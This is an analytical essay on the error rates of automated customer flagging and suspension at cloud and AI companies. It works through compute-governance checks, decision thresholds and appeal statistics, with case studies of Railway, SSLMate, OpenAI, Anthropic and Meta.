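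Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables instead of relying on data from the chip itself. Their software distinguished between training AI models, running finished ones and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. They tested it under narrow conditions, using a single Nvidia H200, 930 five-second recordings, 17 openly available models and 25 other workloads, and they ran every workload themselves, in a loop.

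Both experiments suggest that ordinary training has a recognisable physical signature. Neither measures how often a provider would wrongly flag paying customers, whose work is more varied and may change from hour to hour. Records from a working system would be a better test. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provides 3,430 labelled jobs from such a system, but all of them are deep learning jobs, and the labels don't show whether a job broke a rule.

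A provider would also check each customer many times. At one check every 30 seconds, a customer whose servers run all day is checked 2,880 times a day, and if one positive reading were enough for a flag, almost every customer would soon be flagged. The provider would have to combine readings over hours or days. It could also require more certainty before each flag. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability instead of a yes or no, and they expect a provider to set a higher threshold than a regulator would, to avoid flagging legitimate work.

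### What a reviewer adds

A provider can have a person review each flag before suspending the customer. Suppose the reviewer upholds 90% of the flags on violators and 5% of the flags on innocent customers. Among the million customers, about 41 violators and 500 innocent customers remain flagged, so precision rises from 0.45% to about 7.5%. Among the 2,000 large customers, about 16 violators and one innocent customer remain flagged, and precision reaches about 94%.

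Review makes the narrow check much more accurate, but under the broad check, 12 innocent customers remain flagged for every violator. Review also mistakenly clears some violators, reducing the share caught from 90% to 81%.

These results depend on the reviewer and the software making different mistakes. The usual formulas for requiring two positive results, such as those in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, multiply the two false positive rates. Here that gives 1% × 5%, so one innocent customer in 2,000 would fail both tests. The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent customer who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent customers to fail the second.

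That is hard to achieve in a provider's office. The reviewer sees only the innocent customers the software flagged, and whatever triggered the flag may mislead her too. If the ownership database leaves out the Singapore start-up's founders, and she checks the flag in the same database, she will also trace the company to Hangzhou. Suppose such errors lead her to uphold half of the wrong flags instead of 5%. Precision among the large customers is then 62%, not 94%, and among the million it is 0.8%. If she approves every flag, the review does not improve precision at all.

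One benefit of correlation is that the reviewer would let fewer violators go. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that when two tests tend to agree, the second catches more of the true cases that the first found. But the provider can't measure the correlation by testing the software and the reviewer separately, a difficulty that *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes for medicine. It has to give the reviewer flags from the software, including some it knows to be wrong.

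Experiments in medicine show that an AI system's suggestions can strongly influence a person's judgement. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

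*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment in which pathologists made 560 assessments with AI support. In 38 of them, about 7%, wrong advice led the pathologist to abandon a correct first judgement, and in 29 the advice corrected a wrong one. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier experiment's, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The pathologists also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, which may have protected them. Neither experiment involved cloud accounts, so they are better evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead human reviewers than of how often this happens at cloud providers.

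Workload also affects how well people catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labeled suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A reviewer can uphold a flag with one click, but clearing it may take a morning of checking foreign company records. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations.

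Providers can make the review more independent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI system if they had to decide before they saw its recommendation. Providers could give the reviewer the customer's file without the software's verdict, and mix in some files that the software had not flagged. The National Research Council gave similar advice about polygraph charts. Examiners who see each other's verdicts will agree more but probably be wrong more often, while the average of several separate judgments tends to be more accurate.

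A second AI system is a doubtful substitute for a human reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models were more alike in their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Five models that all confirm a suspension may therefore provide little more evidence than one model would.

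### When to act on a doubtful flag

A 48% chance that a customer is a violator may be high enough to justify asking for documents but too low to justify closing the account. Decision theory offers a way to choose between these responses, which legal scholars usually trace to a 1968 article by John Kaplan.

Let p be the probability that a flagged customer is a violator, W the cost of wrongly suspending an innocent customer, and M the cost of missing a violator. If the provider suspends, there is a 1 − p chance that the customer was innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If the provider leaves the service running, the expected cost is p × M. Suspension is the cheaper choice when:

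p × M > (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to:

p > W ÷ (W + M)

Law students learn a slightly different form of the rule, as in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general version: software should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for suspending an account is a 50% probability of a violation. If a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a missed violator, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) links that ratio to the jurist William Blackstone's saying that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent person suffers.

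The threshold for acting can also be very low. Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not probable, because the disease kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). Schauer and Zeckhauser apply the same logic to wrongdoing, arguing that a school with several good applicants for one post may quietly pass over someone who has a 6% chance of being a sexual harasser.

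AI rules are an extreme case of this argument, because some people fear that a single violator could do enormous damage. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs $1 million and a missed violator costs $1 billion. The threshold for suspending a customer is then about a 0.1% chance that they are a violator. Only 0.45% of the flags on the million customers were right, but that is above the threshold, so suspending all 10,045 flagged customers does less damage than suspending none. The 10,000 innocent customers lose about $10 billion in total, while the 45 violators would have done $45 billion of damage. The conclusion follows from the assumed costs, at least when the only options are to suspend or do nothing.

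If M is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to one in a million. The software missed five violators among the roughly 990,000 customers it did not flag, or about five in a million. Because that rate is above the threshold, the rule would require the provider to suspend every customer, including those the software did not flag. Few people would follow the rule that far, and there are several ways to resist it.

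One option is to deny that the threshold should ever fall so low. Günther argues that in a criminal trial it should stay above one half, because a judge should never convict a defendant they think is probably innocent. But his argument leaves out the benefits of preventing future crime, and prevention is the main reason to cut off a dangerous training run. His minimum therefore fits a permanent ban meant as punishment better than an emergency stop.

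Schauer and Zeckhauser accept low thresholds but give reasons to raise them that apply to most cloud customers. The school turned away an applicant in private, and the applicant could look for work elsewhere. They would require more certainty before an employer dismissed an existing employee, because people build their lives around what they have, and still more if the decision became public and left a stigma. They also hesitate when the suspect may simply share a name with the guilty person. Suppose a school knows only that an applicant is called Ralph Bizzle, that a teacher of that name was once convicted of molesting a child, and that the country has 17 teachers with that name. The chance of guilt is again about 6%, but if this is the wrong man, he has done nothing even slightly suspicious. The Lisbon company's Maria Lopes is in the same position. A provider should therefore require better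 evidence to suspend an existing customer over a name match than to decline a new one over suspicious conduct.

A more practical reply is that the provider has other options. Suppose that, instead of suspending a flagged customer, it freezes the customer's chips at their present number and asks for documents. Say this costs an innocent customer $50,000 and prevents 90% of the damage a violator would do. With M back at $1 billion and p at 0.45%, the expected costs per flagged customer are:

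| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | about $4.5 million |
| Suspend | about $1 million |
| Freeze and ask for documents | about $0.5 million |

The freeze is the better choice, and it lets the innocent customers keep their products running. This result depends on the 90%, which is a guess. A freeze would do little to stop someone who already has enough chips to run a dangerous model, so suspension could be better in that case even at low odds.

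M is also uncertain. It should count only the damage that the suspension would prevent, which may be a small part of the total if a violator can rent chips from another provider the next day. Most violations are also far from catastrophic, and a provider that assumes the worst case for every late form will end up treating all its customers as dangerous. The National Research Council faced a similar problem with polygraph screening and declined to measure the harms on a single scale, because the science was weak and reasonable people disagreed about the values.

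A decision-maker who is unsure how much harm each kind of error would do can use two thresholds. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes such a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward. Doctors should recommend the treatment above the upper threshold, whatever the patient's preferences, and advise against it below the lower one. Between the two, the answer depends on the patient and on evidence that is not yet good enough. For a provider, document requests, freezes and a second reviewer suit the cases that fall between the thresholds.

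A provider that follows the formula may still count only its own losses. It will then suspend customers at much lower odds of a violation than if it also counted their losses.

### Why appeals undercount mistakes

After the suspensions, the figure that outsiders are most likely to see is the overturn rate, the share of appeals that end with the decision reversed. A low one looks like proof of careful enforcement. But a wrongful ban enters the figures only if the customer appeals and wins:

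overturns = bans × wrongful share × share of the wronged who appeal × share of valid appeals granted

Two invented providers show how much this can hide:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful share | 20% | 2% |
| Customers wrongly banned | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share of them who appeal | 10% | 50% |
| Share of valid appeals granted | 50% | 100% |
| Overturns | 100 | 100 |

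Provider A wrongly banned ten times as many customers as Provider B, but both reversed 100 bans, and their overturn rates are close. If one in ten of the rightly banned customers appeals and loses, A hears 1,000 appeals and reverses 10% of them, while B hears 1,080 and reverses 9.3%. A would look slightly more willing to correct itself from the published figures.

Innocent customers have many reasons not to appeal. The notice may have gone to an email account that the ban also closed, or the customer may have switched providers because that was quicker than waiting for an answer. Those who do appeal can lose because of the same error that caused the ban, for example when the reviewer consults the same faulty database. If the rule is flawed or the penalty is too severe, a reviewer who checks only whether the customer broke the rule will uphold the ban and record it as correct.

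Counting reversals can also overstate how often providers make mistakes. A customer who ignores three requests for documents and sends them after the ban will probably get the account back, even though the provider acted reasonably on what it knew. And some customers who did break the rules will persuade the provider to reinstate them.

The wrongful share of bans also differs from the false positive rate. If Provider A has a million customers, nearly all of them innocent, its 2,000 wrongful bans amount to a false positive rate of about 0.2%, even though one ban in five is wrong. A provider can truthfully publish the false positive rate and leave out the wrongful share. To measure the wrongful share, it would have to re-examine a random sample of its bans, including those that nobody appealed, with reviewers who do not know the original verdict.

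## Wrongful suspensions by cloud and AI companies

No large cloud or AI company appears to have published a review of a random sample of its bans, so outsiders cannot measure how many are wrong. The direct evidence is a few well-documented cases, many user complaints, and the totals that one AI company, Anthropic, publishes every six months.

### Railway's eight hours offline

Railway runs software for other developers, partly on its own machines and partly on capacity rented from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), it hosts around 10 million services, databases and other programs for more than three million users, and pays Google Cloud eight figures a year.

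On 19 May 2026, an automated process at Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account, the one that ran its live service. Two Railway employees, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that Google did this "incorrectly", in a sweep that hit many accounts. Their timeline, in UTC, runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
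| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files a top-priority ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the servers remain stopped and the disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Software that Railway runs outside Google Cloud starts to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All the disks are back, but the network is still down |
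| 01:38 | The network returns and Railway serves traffic again |
| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and logins work again |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |

Elsewhere in their report, Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, ten minutes after the first alarm and one minute after the engineers found the cause. The account was therefore suspended for between nine and about 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

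Most of that time went on recovery. Google restored Railway's account but did not restart what the suspension had stopped, and the disks, servers and network each needed separate work. Railway was still waiting to hear whether Google had caused the network delay. As services returned, many programs retried their failed requests at once. This led GitHub, the code-hosting site through which many users log in to Railway, to limit Railway's connections, so some users still could not log in.

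The suspension also took down software that ran on AWS and on Railway's own machines, which Google had no power to suspend. When someone visits a website on Railway, a machine called an edge proxy receives the request and looks up which server runs that site. The proxies kept temporary copies of this directory, but the system that supplied it ran on Google Cloud. When the copies expired, the proxies could no longer find the servers outside Google Cloud, even though those servers were still working.

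Railway took responsibility for this design and plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* quotes a February 2026 analysis in which Railway had already admitted that single failures could spread through its "tightly coupled systems". Google's mistake started the outage, but a sturdier design at Railway would have limited it. Railway's customers, who had no control over either, could not reach their database backups while the dashboard was down. One described an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure cloud in a comment that InfoQ quotes.

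Google reversed the suspension seven minutes after Railway complained at 22:22, which is faster than almost any appeal system could promise. Most of the harm still came after the reversal, because a stopped server does not resume where it left off. In a provider's statistics, the case would nonetheless look like a success. A phone call before the suspension would have helped a customer like Railway far more than a quick appeal.

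InfoQ found no public statement from Google on why it suspended Railway's account. TechRadar reported that Google had detected a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users beforehand. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact individual customers before the restriction. Both could be true if Google warned only some of the affected users. In The Register's *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, an engineer says Railway's contacts at Google "were confused".

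The suspension may have happened because a Railway user was mining cryptocurrency and Google's software attributed this to the whole account, but neither company has said so. Google also has not said how many of the other accounts in the sweep it suspended by mistake, and few of their owners would have had an account manager to call.

### Smaller customers

The process was much slower for SSLMate, which manages website security certificates. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, describes three suspensions in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025). SSLMate uses Google Cloud mainly to reach its customers' own Google accounts, so each suspension broke the service for those customers.

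The first suspension came in 2024, without notice. Google's support staff told Ayer to write from the email address on the account, but Google had disabled that address and his message bounced. When he wrote from another address, they at first refused to deal with him because it wasn't the one on the account. They also asked for his project identification numbers, which he could see only by logging in to the locked account.

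Ayer regained access after several emails, but Google restricted it again the next day. Twelve hours later, Google notified him by automated message that it had reinstated his projects, but he could not log in for another seven hours.

Google suspended SSLMate again on two successive Fridays in October 2025. On the second Friday, Ayer found a notice that Google had detected a violation of its terms of service, with an appeal form. He appealed that day. On Sunday Google notified him by automated email that the suspension now covered all of his Google Cloud access. On Monday his blog post reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Google restored most of the projects shortly afterwards and the rest within hours, but it never told him what the violation was.

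This is only Ayer's side, and Google may have had grounds he does not know about. But Google restored the account three times without asking him to change anything, which makes a violation unlikely. One customer's connection kept working through all three suspensions, although it ran in the same project as the others, so the suspensions were not a reliable way to stop abuse.

Ayer concluded that he could no longer depend on a Google account. He could instead ask customers to give SSLMate permanent access keys, which are easy to set up but could be stolen, or use a safer method that required each customer to complete a seven-step setup. Unpredictable enforcement may therefore push cloud customers towards weaker security.

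A case from 2023 is closer to the know-your-customer checks that governments now want. In OnVoard's *Our production servers was suspended by Google Cloud* (2023), a customer of four years says that Google suspended its production servers because it had not supplied some information in time. Google had asked for the information ten days earlier in an email titled "Important Information Regarding Your Google Account", which the customer missed. More than 24 hours after the suspension, the customer still had no answer from Google. It restored its servers by adding a new billing account, which a customer with something to hide could have done just as easily.

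Google's decision may have been correct under its own rules, so it is not a clear false positive. The company it penalized had missed a deadline, but the penalty was too harsh for that.

### When the reviewer makes it worse

Providers rarely explain their mistakes publicly. DigitalOcean, a mid-sized cloud company, did so in 2019 in *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident*, which remains an unusually frank account of what went wrong in its review.

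A customer called Raisup started ten servers in quick succession and ran them all at full capacity. DigitalOcean's software flagged this as cryptocurrency mining and shut the servers down. One safeguard for customers with a good payment history didn't apply, because Raisup was using credit and had no such history. Many start-ups that train models on free credits would fit the same pattern.

Raisup replied to the notice within 13 minutes and waited 12 hours before an employee unlocked the account. The employee forgot to mark the heavy use as approved, so the software locked the account again about three hours later. Raisup replied within 20 minutes and waited 29 hours before a second employee refused to restore the account, citing its link to an older account that used the same login key. DigitalOcean reversed the decision about four hours later, after Raisup's complaints on Twitter had drawn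 attention. By then Raisup had been without its servers for roughly 46 hours.

Although a colleague had already unlocked the account once, the second reviewer failed to recognise the false positive and treated the shared key as another reason to refuse. DigitalOcean noted that most appeals come from real offenders. That is probably true, and may be why an employee with a long queue would see an appeal as another offender's excuse.

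DigitalOcean said it was considering several changes. Two employees would have to agree before it finally refused an appeal, and they would have to write their own reasons because the company would delete its standard refusal letter. A person would also have to review any account more than 90 days old before the company's software could shut it down. That rule would not protect newer customers, who have the least history to show they are legitimate.

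In both the SSLMate and Raisup cases, the provider acted soon after the complaint became public. But customers who got their accounts back quietly have little reason to write about it, so publicity probably matters less than these cases suggest.

### Mass suspensions at OpenAI

AI companies suspend accounts too, and on a larger scale. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that an "issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a timestamped copy of the updates, records that OpenAI said at 14:20 UTC that it had found the problem and at 19:09 that it had restored access. In the announcement, OpenAI did not describe the issue or give the number of accounts affected.

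OpenAI corrected this error in bulk, so most users did not need to appeal. One user, Madbaron, complained in the OpenAI forum post *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026) that appealing had made things worse. Madbaron said that OpenAI rejected an early appeal within the day, then restored the accounts of people who had waited. Support replied that staff had reviewed Madbaron's ban by hand and that it predated the mass suspension by a day.

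Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which version of events is right. But OpenAI's support staff confirmed that they could not reopen a final decision, even one made before a wider fix. A customer who appeals promptly may therefore use up their only appeal before evidence of a mistake emerges.

Another wave of suspensions, in November 2026, is harder to interpret. Users, including some who paid $200 a month, reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning and that they had lost chat histories and work. According to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report, one user learned that OpenAI had linked the account to another it had closed earlier. The user denied owning the other account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a business news report, says that OpenAI did not publish a specific explanation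 or the total number of accounts closed.

Many of these bans may have been justified. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, found that the complaints came largely from people who had resold free credits, shared accounts or passed OpenAI's models on to others through unofficial services. Others said they had done none of this. The same article describes an earlier ban that was clearly a mistake. OpenAI had banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions). Eleven days later it apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

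Complaints like these show that wrongful bans happen and how customers experience them, but not how common they are. A user who broke the rules can post the same story as one who did not, and the company usually cannot respond publicly without revealing private information. Most people who lose an account also do not post about it.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic is more open than most companies about how many accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and has published totals for bans, appeals and reversals for every half-year since. In mid-2025, it still listed Usage Policy violations as the only ground for a ban, but it then added violations of its terms of service and supported regions policy (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

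| | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate, since Anthropic rounds its totals and may decide an appeal in a later period than the ban.

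Anthropic does not explain why bans jumped in 2026. The longer list of grounds cannot be the only cause, because that list already accompanied the figures for late 2025. *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Claude's paying subscribers more than doubled in 2026, but bans rose much faster, so ordinary growth cannot fully explain the jump either. The cause could have been a surge in fake accounts or a crackdown on users in unsupported countries.

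A breakdown of bans by ground would help to settle this. Separate figures for bans under Anthropic's regional policy would also be the closest thing to a trial of the ultimate-parent test, because that policy includes one of the few ownership tests that an AI company already applies to its customers.

Reversals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans, and the overturn rate roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them, but the totals don't show which. If each reversal corrected a real error, Anthropic had wrongly banned at least 42,000 of the accounts whose appeals it decided in those six months, or about 230 for each day of the period.

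How many more there were depends on the users who never appealed or who appealed and lost. The appeals formula from the previous section gives an estimate. For late 2025, suppose that 10% of wrongly banned users appealed and that Anthropic granted half of their appeals:

1,700 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = 34,000 wrongful bans

34,000 ÷ 1,450,000 ≈ 2.3% of all bans

Both inputs are unmeasured assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The next table shows the wrongful share of bans in late 2025 under other assumptions.

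| Share of wrongly banned users who appealed | All valid appeals granted | Half granted | A quarter granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 3.6% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 13.1% |

The bottom row uses the share of all banned users who appealed, which means assuming that innocent users appeal no more often than guilty ones. That is probably too pessimistic, because someone who opened a thousand fake accounts will open new ones rather than appeal each ban, while a person who has lost a year of work has a good reason to appeal. If so, the true figure is nearer the top of the table. But some innocent users only wanted to try the product and will not appeal either.

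Under the original assumptions, about 840,000 bans in early 2026 would be wrongful, or 7.4% of the total. The estimate would fall by half if Anthropic had started to grant every valid appeal. None of these percentages is a false positive rate, which can't be calculated from Anthropic's totals.

Anthropic's appeal process avoids one of the problems SSLMate had. Banned users can log in to reach the appeal form, export their data (possibly with limits, depending on the violation) and delete their account. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. Anthropic warns that replies currently take longer than normal, but it sets no deadline and does not say whether the organisation can keep working in the meantime.

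### What the other companies publish

OpenAI does not publish comparable worldwide totals. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests for user data and for reports of child abuse material, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI does file a yearly report under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the report covers only EU users and counts warnings as suspensions. The suspension figure therefore overstates how many people lost access. The report also leaves out the API, the service through which businesses build OpenAI's models into their own products.

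Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to publish worldwide totals of suspended cloud accounts, appeals or reversals. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large consumer services, such as Search and YouTube, but not Google Cloud. Amazon's cloud arm files a yearly EU report, AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), and Microsoft's *Report Summaries* page lists one for Azure, but these follow the EU's categories and cover only the EU. DigitalOcean has not remained as open as it was in 2019, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers government requests for information.

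The EU reports may leave out some wrongful suspensions. The European Commission says companies must disclose the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, but this duty applies only to content moderation. A company that cuts off a customer for mining cryptocurrency, or because it cannot trace the customer's owner, has probably not moderated any content, so a mistaken suspension may never be counted. Some infrastructure companies report little moderation of any kind. Akamai (2026), which stores and delivers other companies' web pages, notes that the law does not require hosting providers to look for bad content on their own initiative.

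The public knows roughly how many Claude users won their appeals in 2025, but has no comparable figure for the three largest cloud providers.

### Why these figures do not carry over to large compute customers

Anthropic's figures don't apply to data centres because the two kinds of customer differ too much. Anyone can open a Claude account in minutes, and people who want to abuse the service can open thousands, so violators may make up a large share of the accounts that Anthropic bans. A company that rents several hundred chips from a data centre pays hundreds of thousands of dollars a month or more, so fake customers are probably rarer there and a larger share of suspensions could be wrong.

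Anthropic and compute providers also rely on different evidence. Anthropic checks what users type with classifiers, which are versions of Claude adapted to detect particular violations (Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026)). It can misread a novelist's question about poisons. A compute provider normally cannot see its customers' work, so it is more likely to misidentify a customer's parent company or mistake one workload for another.

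A large customer is also much more likely to appeal than a consumer. A company whose product is offline will call its provider within minutes, as Railway did, so the number of reversals among large customers would be closer to the true number of mistakes. Consumers lose less on average, though someone who kept years of notes in ChatGPT may lose a lot.

Small cloud customers are in the worst position. Like Railway, SSLMate and Raisup had businesses to run, but they had to appeal through forms and support queues as consumers do. Egan and Heim's lighter checks on all cloud customers would apply to thousands of companies like them.

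## What online platforms show about automated bans

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other consumer platforms remove millions of posts and close millions of accounts, largely with software. They handle appeals through the same kind of forms and queues that SSLMate and Raisup faced. They publish far more about their mistakes than cloud companies do, partly because EU law requires it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, re-examines a sample of its removals, whether or not anyone appealed. However, most of the published figures concern single posts, and a suspended cloud customer is more like someone who has lost a whole account.

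### A father cleared by the police

In February 2021, a father in California, whom the press calls Mark, took photos of an infection on his toddler's genitals. A nurse asked the parents to send pictures before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. Google rejected his appeal, Gizmodo reports.

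Google's software had scanned the photos when Mark's phone uploaded them, and Google had reported him to the police. The San Francisco police reviewed his data and concluded that "no crime occurred", according to Information Age, but Google still would not reopen his account. Mark lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photos, as well as his Google phone plan (The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*).

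People at Google had looked at the images and agreed with the software. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* describes a second father in the same position. According to the New York Times reporter who investigated both cases, neither man recovered his account, though one retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police.

The police had to decide whether Mark had committed a crime, while Google had to decide whether a picture broke its rules. A moderator who sees only the picture does not know about the doctor's appointment that explains it. Google now lets the owner of a disabled account sign in to read an explanation and start an appeal (Google's *Your account is disabled*). Mark did get an appeal, but he needed a reviewer who would consider the medical context, or a rule that made Google take account of the police's finding.

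A compute customer could be in the same position. Even if the Commerce Department cleared a company of evading export controls, its cloud provider could keep the account closed under the provider's own terms of service.

In 2021, Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts as a result, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). The share of those closures that were mistakes is unknown, but if it were only one in a thousand, Google would have wrongly disabled about 270 accounts.

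### The Instagram and Facebook bans of 2025

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Instagram or Facebook accounts, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 people signed a petition. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several cases, including that of a former teacher in London it calls Ryan.

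Instagram banned Ryan in May under its child exploitation policy. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him too. Facebook let him back in two days later, but Instagram did not. Whatever triggered the first ban was probably still in place, as it was when DigitalOcean's software locked Raisup out a second time.

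Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied any wider problem. It declined to comment on individual users, though it often reversed a ban after the BBC raised it. A dress shop owner in Eindhoven, who lost an account with over 5,000 followers in April, got it back the week the BBC asked about it. These reversals are decent evidence that those bans were wrong, but they are little help in judging the other complaints, because journalists pick the most credible cases and some of the petition's signers had presumably broken the rules.

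Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’: Locked out Meta users accused of ‘vicious’ act* reports similar complaints from users in Massachusetts. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published its first decision on an account ban, in a case that drew more than 750 public comments. Most came from people who did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Some said strangers had hijacked their accounts first. The Board cannot hear these people's appeals because its charter does not cover them. Meta chose to refer the one case the Board decided.

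In that case, Meta had permanently banned an Instagram user who had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but was troubled that Meta had found the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Press attention has similarly helped other users get harmless accounts reopened.

The Board also found that Instagram has almost no penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. Facebook can suspend a user for a set period, but Instagram can only stop them from broadcasting live, which many users never do. A reviewer with doubts about a serious violation therefore has no moderate option, such as making the account read-only for a month.

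### Meta's checks on its own removals

Meta measures precision much as the polygraph and intrusion researchers would want, by having staff relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on as violating or not. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

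Meta chooses the sample and employs or instructs the people who label it. Two people may label the same post, and a third may settle disagreements, but they all apply Meta's own rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the measure covers "the majority" of enforcement but does not specify what it omits. The measure also covers only content, so it gives no error rate for account bans.

The same mistakes can look tiny as a share of all posts. Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that this amounted to about 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or around 570,000 a day across both.

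A single average can also hide a category in which most of the errors matter. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts for spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 8 million violent ones with only 60%. Overall precision is still 91%:

(276 million + 4.8 million) ÷ 308 million ≈ 91%

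Meta measures each kind of violation separately before it adds up the mistakes. A cloud provider would have to do the same, because it probably closes far more accounts for stolen credit cards and cryptocurrency mining than it ever will under export rules. A good overall figure could therefore hide a very poor record on ownership checks.

Errors also come in bursts. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026 and the sweep that caught Railway seem to have been bursts too. An appeal system sized for an average week will be overwhelmed during a burst, when the largest share of appeals is valid.

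### Error rates reported in Europe

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures on automated moderation that eight platforms reported under the Digital Services Act for July to December 2025. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were right, and recall is the detection rate.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
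|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
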